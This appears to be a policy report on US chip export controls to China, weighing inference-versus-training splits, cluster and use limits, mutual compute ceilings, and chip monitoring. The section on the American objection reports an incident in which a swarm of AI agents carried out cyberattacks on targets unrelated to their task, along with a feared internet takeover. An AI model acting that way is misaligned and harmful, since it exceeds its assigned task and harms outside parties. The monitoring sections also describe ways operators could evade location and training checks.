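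Beijing has not let in every chip its companies could buy, which suggests it cares about more than compute. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Its policy supports his view, since it made room for American chips in training, where Huawei's are weakest, and reserved the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. DeepSeek's plans fit this pattern, as TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

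Beijing may also have been bargaining. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a collection of expert comments from September 2025, suggested that China was pressuring Nvidia to gain leverage over Jensen Huang, who seemed to have influence with Trump. An analyst told TIME in early 2026 that China had good reason to look as though it might block the chips. This explanation fits the events of 2025, when China discouraged purchases of the H20 and Washington then offered the much stronger H200.

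However, China got no better offer after turning away the H200. Nvidia stopped shipping the chip, and Washington restricted rented computing. If Beijing was mainly holding out for a better chip, it now has a strong reason to let in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong. If they stay there, self-reliance is the more likely reason it refused the chip.

For now, the evidence suggests that Beijing puts self-reliance first, so what Chinese companies would pay for chips is a poor guide to what their government would concede for them. The Hong Kong stockpile, for example, would be worth more than $60 billion at black-market prices, but Beijing would be reluctant to accept it even for free.

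### Do the controls speed up indigenization?

Huang has long argued that the controls help Chinese competitors by handing them the market. He called the move from Nvidia to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

Others think China would have replaced American chips anyway. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that China is developing every layer of AI, from chips to applications (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). IFP argues that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips even if American ones were available, so US sales would barely slow China's shift to domestic chips. China's success in electric cars, which CSIS cites, is a useful comparison because Chinese carmakers became world leaders without an embargo to push them.

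The timing suggests that the controls added urgency to China's push for self-reliance. China created a Communist Party commission to direct science and technology in 2023, months after the first chip controls, and Huawei plans to remove American components from its whole supply chain. Trivium China doesn't think Inner Mongolia's plan to expand computing tenfold assumes access to Nvidia chips.

Huawei can't make enough AI chips for its existing customers, mainly because it lacks memory. Export controls restrict its access to memory, and to the machines and foundries that would help it produce more. The controls have probably made China try harder to make its own chips while reducing how many it can produce. The extra effort could matter more in the 2030s, once Chinese suppliers have replaced some of the restricted inputs.

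The long-term effect could make relief harmful to China. Suppose, in the first example, that American sales slowed the growth of Chinese output so that it doubled each year instead of tripling. In year three, China would have 56 units with relief and 54 without it. In year four, it would have 112 with relief and 162 without, and its total from today through year four would be 217 units with relief and 242 without. A Chinese planner who believed this would refuse the chips even if they were free.

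Such a large slowdown is unlikely while a shortage of memory, not a lack of customers, limits Huawei's production. Beijing can also prevent much of the slowdown by allowing American chips for training and reserving inference for Chinese chips, as it tried to do in July. China would then get most of the benefit of relief while its chipmakers kept growing.

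## Easing controls on inference chips while restricting training

One possible form of relief is for Washington to allow sales to China of chips suited to running finished models (inference), while still restricting chips suited to training new ones. Chinese companies could then serve their customers but could not carry out the largest training runs. This is the reverse of Beijing's approach, which has tried to let in American chips for training and reserve inference for Chinese ones.

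The Trump administration came close to this policy when it licensed Nvidia's H20 for sale to China, although China accepted no limit on training in return. According to the Rhodium Group, the administration licensed the chip to keep Huawei from taking over the Chinese market. The safety case for easing controls only on inference chips is separate, and it depends on how much they differ from training chips.

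### Arithmetic, memory and links

In training, a model processes thousands of tokens (fragments of text) at once. The chip can use each weight it reads from memory for many tokens, so training speed usually depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic and on the links between them.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available at once, so the work resembles training. In decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and memory speed limits how fast it can do so.

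Most of the figures below come from Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, its product page for the H200 and its 2026 datasheet for a server with eight B200s, a Blackwell chip. A customer who asked for the H20's datasheet on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, was told to contact the sales team. The H20 figures come from IFP and from *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

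| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Chip-to-chip link (gigabytes a second) | Bytes of memory read per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 900 | 13.5 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 900 | 1.7 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 900 | 2.4 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 1.8 |

(Nvidia advertises twice these arithmetic speeds, which its chips reach only if half the weights are zero in a set pattern.)

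The H20 has eight times as much memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed as the H100. Suppose a model has 50 billion weights of one byte each and needs about 100 billion operations to generate a token. An H100 would take 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic and 15 milliseconds to read the weights. An H20 would take 0.34 milliseconds for the arithmetic but only 12.5 for the reading, so it would finish first. This is consistent with *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), which claims that one of Nvidia's chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference.

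The H20's advantage depends on how many conversations the chip is serving at once. Each time a chip reads the model's weights, it can produce a token for each of many conversations. Beyond about 44 conversations, the H20 takes longer to do the arithmetic than the H100 takes to read the weights, so the H100 is faster. Long conversations can restore the H20's advantage, because the chip also has to read stored data about each one.

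The H20's chip-to-chip links are as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's, so the H20 can be used to train models, though slowly.

### Matching 10,000 H100s

An H100 does 6.7 times as much arithmetic as an H20, so a developer would need about 67,000 H20s to match 10,000 H100s. The table uses IFP's price of $12,000 for an H20 and assumes $30,000 for an H100. For power, it assumes 400 watts for an H20 and uses Nvidia's maximum of 700 watts for an H100.

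| | H100 | H20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 67,000 | 6.7 |
| Cost of chips | $300 million | $800 million | 2.7 |
| Power for the chips alone | 7 megawatts | 27 megawatts | 3.8 |
| Network connections, at one per chip | 10,000 | 67,000 | 6.7 |

SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a 400-gigabit network connection for each H100, and switches that can take 64 such connections. A standard three-layer network of these switches can connect up to 65,536 chips at full speed, so 67,000 H20s would need a fourth layer, larger switches or slower connections. Slower connections might be enough, since each H20 has fewer results to send than an H100.

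Training would still be less efficient on so many chips. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *AReaL-Hex* that five H20s couldn't train as fast as one H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of using many chips together, but based on arithmetic speed alone, it should take nearly seven H20s to match one H800.

A developer without enough better chips might well accept this. The 67,000 chips would be less than 7 percent of the H20s that Chinese companies bought in 2024.

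### Reinforcement learning

A larger problem with the split is that developers increasingly use inference to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating each attempt, or rollout, is inference. SemiAnalysis describes the version DeepSeek used for R1, in which the model writes several answers to every question.

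Rollouts take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that they accounted for 64 percent of the average training step with a 7-billion-parameter model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that they use up to 70 percent of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens, and predicts that the share will grow as models take on longer tasks.

Gao and colleagues tested a longer task, in which a model fixed software over many turns, and found that generation took a smaller share of the time, 54 percent. Weight updates took 23 percent, and much of the rest went to setup of the software environments, which runs on ordinary processors. Counting only generation and updates, which need AI chips, generation took 70 percent of the time, close to the other results. These were small models, and the share at a leading laboratory could be different.

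A developer can run inference and training on separate chips. Yan and colleagues found that, per dollar, an H20 generates 2.7 times as much text as an H800, while an H800 does 3.1 times as much training as an H20. For the same budget, a mix of the two trained up to 1.5 times as fast as the best existing systems on a single type of chip.

Inference chips therefore make a developer's training chips more useful. In Gao and colleagues' test, the H800s spent 23 percent of their time updating weights. If H20s took over all the generation and ordinary processors handled the rest, the same H800s could in theory complete about four times as many training steps. Data transfers and waiting would reduce the gain, but licensing only H20s would still add to China's training capacity.

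Some rollouts need fast arithmetic. In a game with many turns, where the model keeps rereading a growing history, two H800s took as little as 53 percent of the time taken by six H20s, which together cost about the same. The H20s were faster on maths problems with long answers, taking 49 to 79 percent of the H800s' time. Withholding fast chips would therefore slow the training of agents that act over many steps more than the training of models that reason at length.

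### How developers divide their compute

Besides running rollouts, developers use inference to improve models by generating synthetic data, which is text written by one model to train another. A finished model can also often give better answers if it has more compute to reason with. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* adds automated AI research to these uses and argues that inference capacity now largely determines how fast AI advances.

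Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, account for a small share of spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent for its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Many of those experiments are also training runs, so the remainder isn't all inference.

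Epoch AI compares research and development with the cost of serving customers.

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Compute for serving customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

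The Anthropic figures come from press reports, while the Chinese ones come from stock market filings. If Z.ai had bought inference chips in 2025, it would have had few customers to serve with them and plenty of research to run on them. Larger Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba may have a very different balance between serving customers and research.

None of these figures shows how much compute goes to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis earlier judged that laboratories still spent little on it compared with pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By contrast, Cursor, an American maker of coding software, says that 85 percent of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model went into further training and reinforcement learning on top of an open model. That figure doesn't separate the two, but it shows how much a company can do without pre-training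 its own model.

This matters for China because it already has good open models. Cursor built the previous version, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. A ban on new pre-training runs wouldn't stop Chinese developers from improving the models they have, and inference chips would help them do it.

### Limits on chip specifications

A limit based on chip specifications is the easiest to administer, because BIS can check a chip before export and doesn't need access to Chinese data centres. But as Ansari points out, export controls rely on the assumption that nobody will combine weaker chips to get the same compute as restricted ones, and the controls can't prevent this.

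IFP would control inference chips by adding memory speed to the thresholds, or by restricting data-centre chips packaged with controlled high-bandwidth memory. BIS's January 2026 policy partly takes the first approach by capping memory speed. The cap slows rollouts, but it also abandons the attempt to ease controls on inference while restricting training, because a chip with slow arithmetic and slow memory isn't much use for inference either.

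A chip that could run models but not train them would be a better solution, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this may be impossible against a capable opponent. Some inference chips lack the operations for adjusting weights, but a skilled team could approximate those operations or move them to other chips. Even a perfect inference-only chip could produce rollouts and synthetic data for training elsewhere.

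### Limits on clusters

A second approach is to let China buy the chips but limit how many it can connect. The United States already prohibits supplying certain chips for a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system capable of at least 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed and fit in roughly 15,000 cubic feet.

At 40 percent of full speed, 2,700 H20s would complete about 5 × 10^24 operations in a year, half the EU AI Act's training threshold. They could still answer many queries, because a company can spread inference over many separate sites. Cluster limits can therefore restrict pre-training while allowing inference quite well, if they are enforced. IFP suspects that Tencent broke the supercomputer rule when it trained its Hunyuan-Large model, since training within the limit would have taken four to nine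 months. It also says Chinese companies would have needed about 500 separate clusters to use their 2025 orders of 1.3 million H20s legally.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect this way because the site that generates rollouts only has to send text to the training site and occasionally receive new weights. Gao and colleagues moved the 61 gigabytes of a 32-billion-weight model between clusters in 30 seconds over an ordinary network protocol. That is about 2 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the links between H20s. *HetRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning across different types of chips in distant locations.

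*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that training a very powerful model on thousands of home computers will probably never be practical, so regulators can concentrate on data centres. But a dozen medium-sized data centres would be enough for rollouts. Regulators could count linked sites together, as the November 2026 rule does, but a site that serves customers also has to receive new weights whenever the company updates its model.

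The effect of a cluster limit also depends on its unit. A limit on total processing performance, set at the November rule's threshold, would allow about 760 H200s or 5,100 H20s. The H20s would have more than five times the total memory bandwidth and could generate far more rollouts, so a limit meant to cover reinforcement learning would have to count memory bandwidth as well as processing performance.

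### Rules on use

The third approach is to sell the chips for some uses and prohibit other uses. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule includes such an exception for commercial recommender systems. A deal could define training as any work that changes a model's weights, and count the rollouts used in training towards the limit on training, wherever they were run.

Such a rule would need monitoring inside Chinese data centres. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a classifier that looks for training in routine data from the chips, and reports better resistance to evasion than earlier methods. Such a monitor might catch weight updates but would have more trouble with rollouts, because a chip does the same work whether its answer goes to a customer or into a training set. To tell which, inspectors would have to check the company's records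 and network traffic.

A rule on use is still the only one of the three that can work when training and inference are hard to separate, since it can count inference as training when it serves that purpose. It is also the least useful if inspectors lack access. Until they have it, a cluster limit would at least keep the largest pre-training runs difficult. Either way, the number of inference chips would need its own ceiling, because a limit on weight updates would not cover using inference to produce synthetic data or to get better answers from finished models.

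### Evidence for or against a split

Developers could test whether easing controls on inference chips is safe by taking one pre-trained model, increasing the compute for rollouts tenfold and then a hundredfold, and measuring its ability to carry out cyberattacks or do AI research. If its abilities soon levelled off, restricting pre-training would hold back the most dangerous ones, and China could have inference chips at fairly low risk. If its abilities kept improving, the H20 should fall under the same limit as the H100.

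China's own experience is a poor test of easing controls on inference chips while restricting training, because its developers also have smuggled and rented Blackwells. A trial at a few Chinese data centres would be more informative. If nearly all the work on licensed inference chips served customers, and inspectors could find rollouts that the operator had deliberately hidden among it, the policy would have some value. Beijing might still see little value in it, since it wants to keep the inference market for Huawei.

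## Limits on China alone or on both countries

A deal could limit computing in China alone or in both China and the United States. If it limited both, their ceilings could be the same or different.

| Form of limit | What China would promise | What the United States would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| China only | Stay under a ceiling on its chips or training runs | Supply chips, with no limit on its own companies |
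| Fixed ratio | Keep its compute to a set share of the American total | Disclose its own total and, in a stricter version, stop adding to it |
| Equal ceilings | Stay under the same total as the United States | Stop growing long before China has to |
| Activity limits | Stop certain work, such as training runs above a threshold | Stop the same work and let outsiders check |

A fixed ratio doesn't by itself slow either country's growth in compute. If China could have one unit of compute for every five in the United States, American companies could grow from 100 units to 800 while China grew from 20 to 160. Washington would set the ratio by itself under both the AI Frontiers proposal to peg chip sales to the performance of Chinese chips and John Moolenaar's proposal to cap China's compute at 10 percent of American capacity. Neither proposal would limit total American compute, and export controls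 can't stop Chinese factories from making enough chips to exceed the ratio.

Limits on activities don't require the two governments to agree on how many chips each may own. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 13,000 H100s at full speed for 90 days, and China already has roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If both countries capped their runs at that size, extra American chips would let China serve more customers and do more experiments, but would not increase the size of its largest permitted run. Relief would then be less risky for the United States, at least while China kept to the limit.

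### A bargaining example

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. The United States offers China enough chips to reach 20 units if China agrees to stay at 20 for three years.

If China expects to stay near 10 without a deal, the offer doubles its compute to 20. If it expects to reach 30 on its own by the end of year three, the deal would leave it with 10 units fewer, and it will probably refuse. It might also sign for the extra compute and leave early. If its own supply grew from 10 to 30 at a steady percentage rate, it would pass 20 after about 23 months, and from then on China would have less compute inside the deal than outside.

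So far the example assumes that Chinese leaders care only about how much compute China has. If they care about their position relative to the United States, they also have to consider growth in US compute. Suppose that without a limit, US compute doubles every year and reaches 800 units after three years.

| After three years | United States | China | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
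| No deal | 800 | 30 | 4% |
| Ceiling of 20 on China only | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Ceilings of 100 and 20 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Equal ceilings of 100 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

(The last row adds the 10 units of relief to the 30 that China would have had anyway.)

American growth makes the one-sided offer look worse, because China would take the chips and still fall from 10 percent of the American total to 2.5 percent. But the same growth makes a mutual limit attractive, even with a lower ceiling for China. If China expected to have 30 units of compute without a deal, it would refuse a ceiling of 20 if US compute were going to stay at 100 anyway. But if it expected US compute to pass 150 without a deal, it should accept a ceiling of 20 in return for an American limit of 100, because its 30 units would otherwise be less than a fifth of the American total.

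The chips themselves account for little of this. With ceilings of 100 for the United States and 10 for China, China would have 10 percent of the American total even without relief from export controls, compared with 4 percent without a deal. If Beijing cares mainly about its relative position, Washington's most valuable offer is a limit on American companies. McGuire also expects a China under pressure to value such a limit.

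That offer also requires the largest concession from Washington. In the example, the United States would give up 700 units of compute, and its lead would shrink from about 27:1 to 5:1. Washington would have no reason to agree unless it thought an unrestricted race was dangerous in itself.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best-known precedent for unequal ceilings is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships, mainly battleships, in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The strongest navies had to make cuts, and the United States and others scrapped dozens of ships.

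Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but Japan accepted 60, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also thought Japan would do worse in an unlimited race against American industry. The same reasoning would lead China to accept ceilings of 100 and 20.

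Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. They considered it a mark of inferiority and thought it left Japan too weak to defend itself against the American fleet. As these officers gained influence in the 1930s, Japan demanded equal ceilings, which the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Katō's forecast proved correct, because American shipyards vastly outbuilt Japan's in the war that followed.

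An agreement with unequal compute limits can therefore serve the weaker country's interests and still fail if later leaders care more about equal status or are more confident about their chances in a race. If the ratio between the two countries' limits moved towards equality on a fixed schedule, China would avoid the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib think it would refuse, but the United States would have to plan for the end of its lead.

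### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposal for a mutual limit is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would apply the same rules on training to both countries:

- no training run could exceed 10^24 FLOP;
- a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site;
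- smaller runs would need no permission.

For models that existed before the treaty, the limit on further training would be 10^23 FLOP. Companies could go on running those models.

These limits are severe. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and the institute counted between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24 in mid-2025. The institute chose a low ceiling because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms would let developers do more without exceeding it.

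Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP but two years to perform 10^24, so an undeclared cluster below the limit would be of little use for a banned training run.

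The draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its chips, even if its arithmetic is slow. Fourteen of Nvidia's 96-gigabyte H20s would exceed that limit, while exceeding the arithmetic limit would take 107. The memory limit would therefore cover inference chips that could otherwise generate large amounts of training data unnoticed.

Export controls would continue under the treaty, but China would get relief from them by joining. Members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, as long as the treaty's technical body tracked the chips. Sales to countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial, as many sales to China do now. If China left, it would lose the presumption of approval for new chips.

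Relief on chipmaking equipment would be much harder to get. Each sale between members would need the consent of an executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Washington could therefore keep blocking the machines that China most wants. The institute would require this consent because a country could join, build up its chip factories and then withdraw.

The council could limit yearly chip production, but the treaty would not set a quota for each country's chips. The United States would probably keep its much larger stock and could serve far more users with it. Still, the institute acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead under the treaty, and that neither government currently has the political will to sign it.

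Tying chip supply to membership could work with a less drastic ceiling. Negotiators who wanted to disrupt the industry less might limit training runs to 10^26 FLOP, but many of the most capable models would now fit under that limit.

### How better algorithms erode a ceiling

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

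According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their thresholds to 10^25. McCandlish also said that computing power remains an important foundation of AI research, so a limit on it would still matter.

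A lower threshold would need lowering again before long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a common scale of ability and compared the results with the compute used in training. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. The general formula is:

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly gain)^t

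If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 36 in two years. A developer could then match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs with about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who used the full 10^26 FLOP could match a run that would take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP with today's algorithms, so the same ceiling would allow a much more capable model.

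The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends on how much ability improves with extra compute, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models. Their estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. The table shows how different rates, including the older threefold estimate used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would affect a ceiling of 10^26.

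| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 13,000 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,400 |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 360 |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^22 | 5 |

(The chip counts assume full speed.)

The number of chips matters because inspectors have to find them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that governments can locate data centres with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. Two years of sixfold annual gains would shrink the data centre needed to match today's 10^26 FLOP run from the easy end of that range to the doubtful part. The institute's own thresholds would have the same problem. In about two and a half years at that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, too small to report, would match a run today at the proposed ban threshold of 10^24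 FLOP.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for most agreements that rely on checking compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26. By his guess, Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26, and this year's better methods would reduce that only to 10^26, which is still a large run. His reply suggests that a compute limit could work for some time yet, but it doesn't help with a ceiling that stays the same for years.

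One remedy is a schedule for lowering the ceiling. If the schedule assumed a sixfold yearly gain, the ceiling would fall from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. Both governments would have to accept in advance that their companies' permitted runs would shrink. Leaving the cuts to later negotiation would be riskier. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold in an emergency, but after 30 days either government could veto the change.

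The draft's own remedy is to restrict research on more efficient training as well as compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that if developers stopped increasing training compute, models would still improve at more than half the recent rate, which shows why the drafters thought limits on compute wouldn't be enough. But a government that agreed to this would have to police what researchers write and discuss as well as what runs in its data centres, and inspectors couldn't verify compliance by counting, as they can with chips.

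Negotiators could also limit results instead of operations. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A better algorithm lowers the loss, so a limit on loss would restrict some of the progress that a FLOP ceiling misses. But Kaplan points out that pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. A deal based on loss would need a separate limit for that stage.

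### The American objection

The American case against limiting US firms is that a ceiling would stop the United States from using its main advantage, compute, while China went on improving its algorithms. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls chips the most important ingredient in AI development. It says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI could soon help governments repress their citizens and alter the balance of power.

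Much of this objection is to limiting the United States alone. The people who drafted the treaty agree that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a pause only if it is verifiable and includes China.

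The stronger reply is that a lead over China doesn't protect Americans from American models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared in September that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, some of the 700 units the United States gives up in the example would have gone into models it couldn't control. Someone who thinks companies can handle such risks without slowing down will think the United States loses much more from the same deal.

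Amodei would keep the controls rather than trade them. In his plan, companies in democracies would slow down together, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. The controls would protect the American lead while American companies used part of it to make their models safer. McGuire estimates that lead at about eight months, which doesn't allow much slowing down unless the controls widen it or China slows down too.

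### The Chinese objection

China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's essay within days. Beijing's objection to a one-sided limit is understandable because China would promise to stay behind while the United States remained free to grow. China would also accept a restriction on its own factories, which American export controls can hinder but can't cap. In the example, it would end up with 2.5 percent of the American total, less than if it had refused.

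The reply is that China already faces a one-sided limit and gets nothing for it. The controls hold back its compute without its agreement, while a deal would at least bring chips and could have a fixed end date. In the example, China would be ahead in absolute terms for the first 23 months. Chinese companies, which want the chips, might therefore accept a one-sided deal of about a year.

China's government is less likely to agree, given how few H200s it has let in. A training limit that applied equally to both countries would better address its objection, because China wouldn't have to accept a lower limit than the United States. The United States could still keep more chips. The limit would also restrain American companies, and the example suggests Beijing values that more than relief from the export controls.

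If Washington won't limit its own companies, it could set China's ceiling above anything China expects to reach during the deal. Beijing would give up little compute by agreeing, but the ceiling would hardly restrain Chinese AI. The main benefit to Washington would be the right to inspect Chinese data centres, which might justify supplying a modest number of chips.

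## Making relief conditional on monitoring

The January 2026 policy on the H200 contains the most detailed conditions the US government has attached to chip relief. They were not written to support a compute limit, but they are a useful starting point for working out what monitoring would have to add.

### The conditions on H200 licences

The policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, qualifies easily, while Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, exceeds both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit just under the thresholds, as it did with the H800 and the H20.

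The volume limit applies to each product separately. The combined processing performance of the H200s sent to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received since the H200 went on sale. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that this would allow just under a million H200s. AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, would have its own allowance, so the rule doesn't cap China's total imports of compute.

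Before each shipment, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale picks a sample of chips and tests them to confirm their arithmetic performance, memory speed, memory capacity and link speed. These tests don't show where the chips will go.

For that, the Bureau of Industry and Security relies mainly on what the exporter certifies about the buyer. The exporter has to:

- confirm that the chips aren't for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons;
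- describe how the buyer screens its customers and guards its building;
- name any remote users in China, Macau and six other countries, or with parent companies there.

If the buyer rents out the chips, its customers can't share model weights trained on them with anyone the licence doesn't name unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop customers from publishing the weights of models trained on rented H200s. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

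BIS can check these statements by any method, but the rule doesn't require inspections or location reports once the chips are in China. Tang and Tran conclude that the terms are hard to audit and enforce there. A company can move chips after importing them, or use a shell company to hide who is using them. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, also makes it hard to tell which buyers are military.

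The conditions protect American customers' supply more than they control what happens in China. That fits the goal of strengthening the American technology ecosystem, which Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave in the Bureau of Industry and Security announcement.

### Ways to monitor exported chips

The near-term methods that Avellar and Grunewald describe address a chip's location, user and use separately. The table adds two methods that would take longer: workload records signed by the chip and licences that expire.

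| Method | Who would run it | What it shows | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-delay check | Chipmaker, at BIS's request | Roughly where a running chip is | Early use | Says nothing about the user or the work |
| Inspection | BIS or accredited auditors | Which chips are in a building | In use | Needs access and a lot of staff |
| Chip registry | BIS | Which chips should be where | Not yet built | Depends on honest reports of resale |
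| Customer checks | Exporter, with outside audits | Who owns the buyer | In use | Front companies; little use after the sale |
| Signed workload records | Data centre, checked by inspectors | How much computing went into which jobs | Needs years of research | Chips may not resist tampering by a state |
| Expiring licence | Chipmaker or a joint body | Nothing by itself, but it can stop a chip | Needs development | China would regard it as a kill switch |

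BIS is a small agency, and the administration's 2027 budget request of $450 million wouldn't give it all the resources it needs for monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want private auditors to do much of this work. No system for accrediting them exists yet, and Beijing would have to let them in.

### Checking location by signal delay

A signal-delay check uses the time a message takes to reach a chip and come back:

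1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it, so that another device can't answer for it.
3. The server measures the delay and works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 4 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

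An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by adding delay. Making it look closer is harder, but an operator might do it by using unusually fast lines, taking over one of the servers, or extracting the chip's secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting that key as the main security problem.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the on-chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, about the price of 80 to 420 H200s.

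Location verification is also spreading. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In February Tang and Tran found that Nvidia's location software seemed to work only on Blackwell chips, which China can't legally buy. A basic version has worked on the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200, so extending it to the H200 may not be very difficult.

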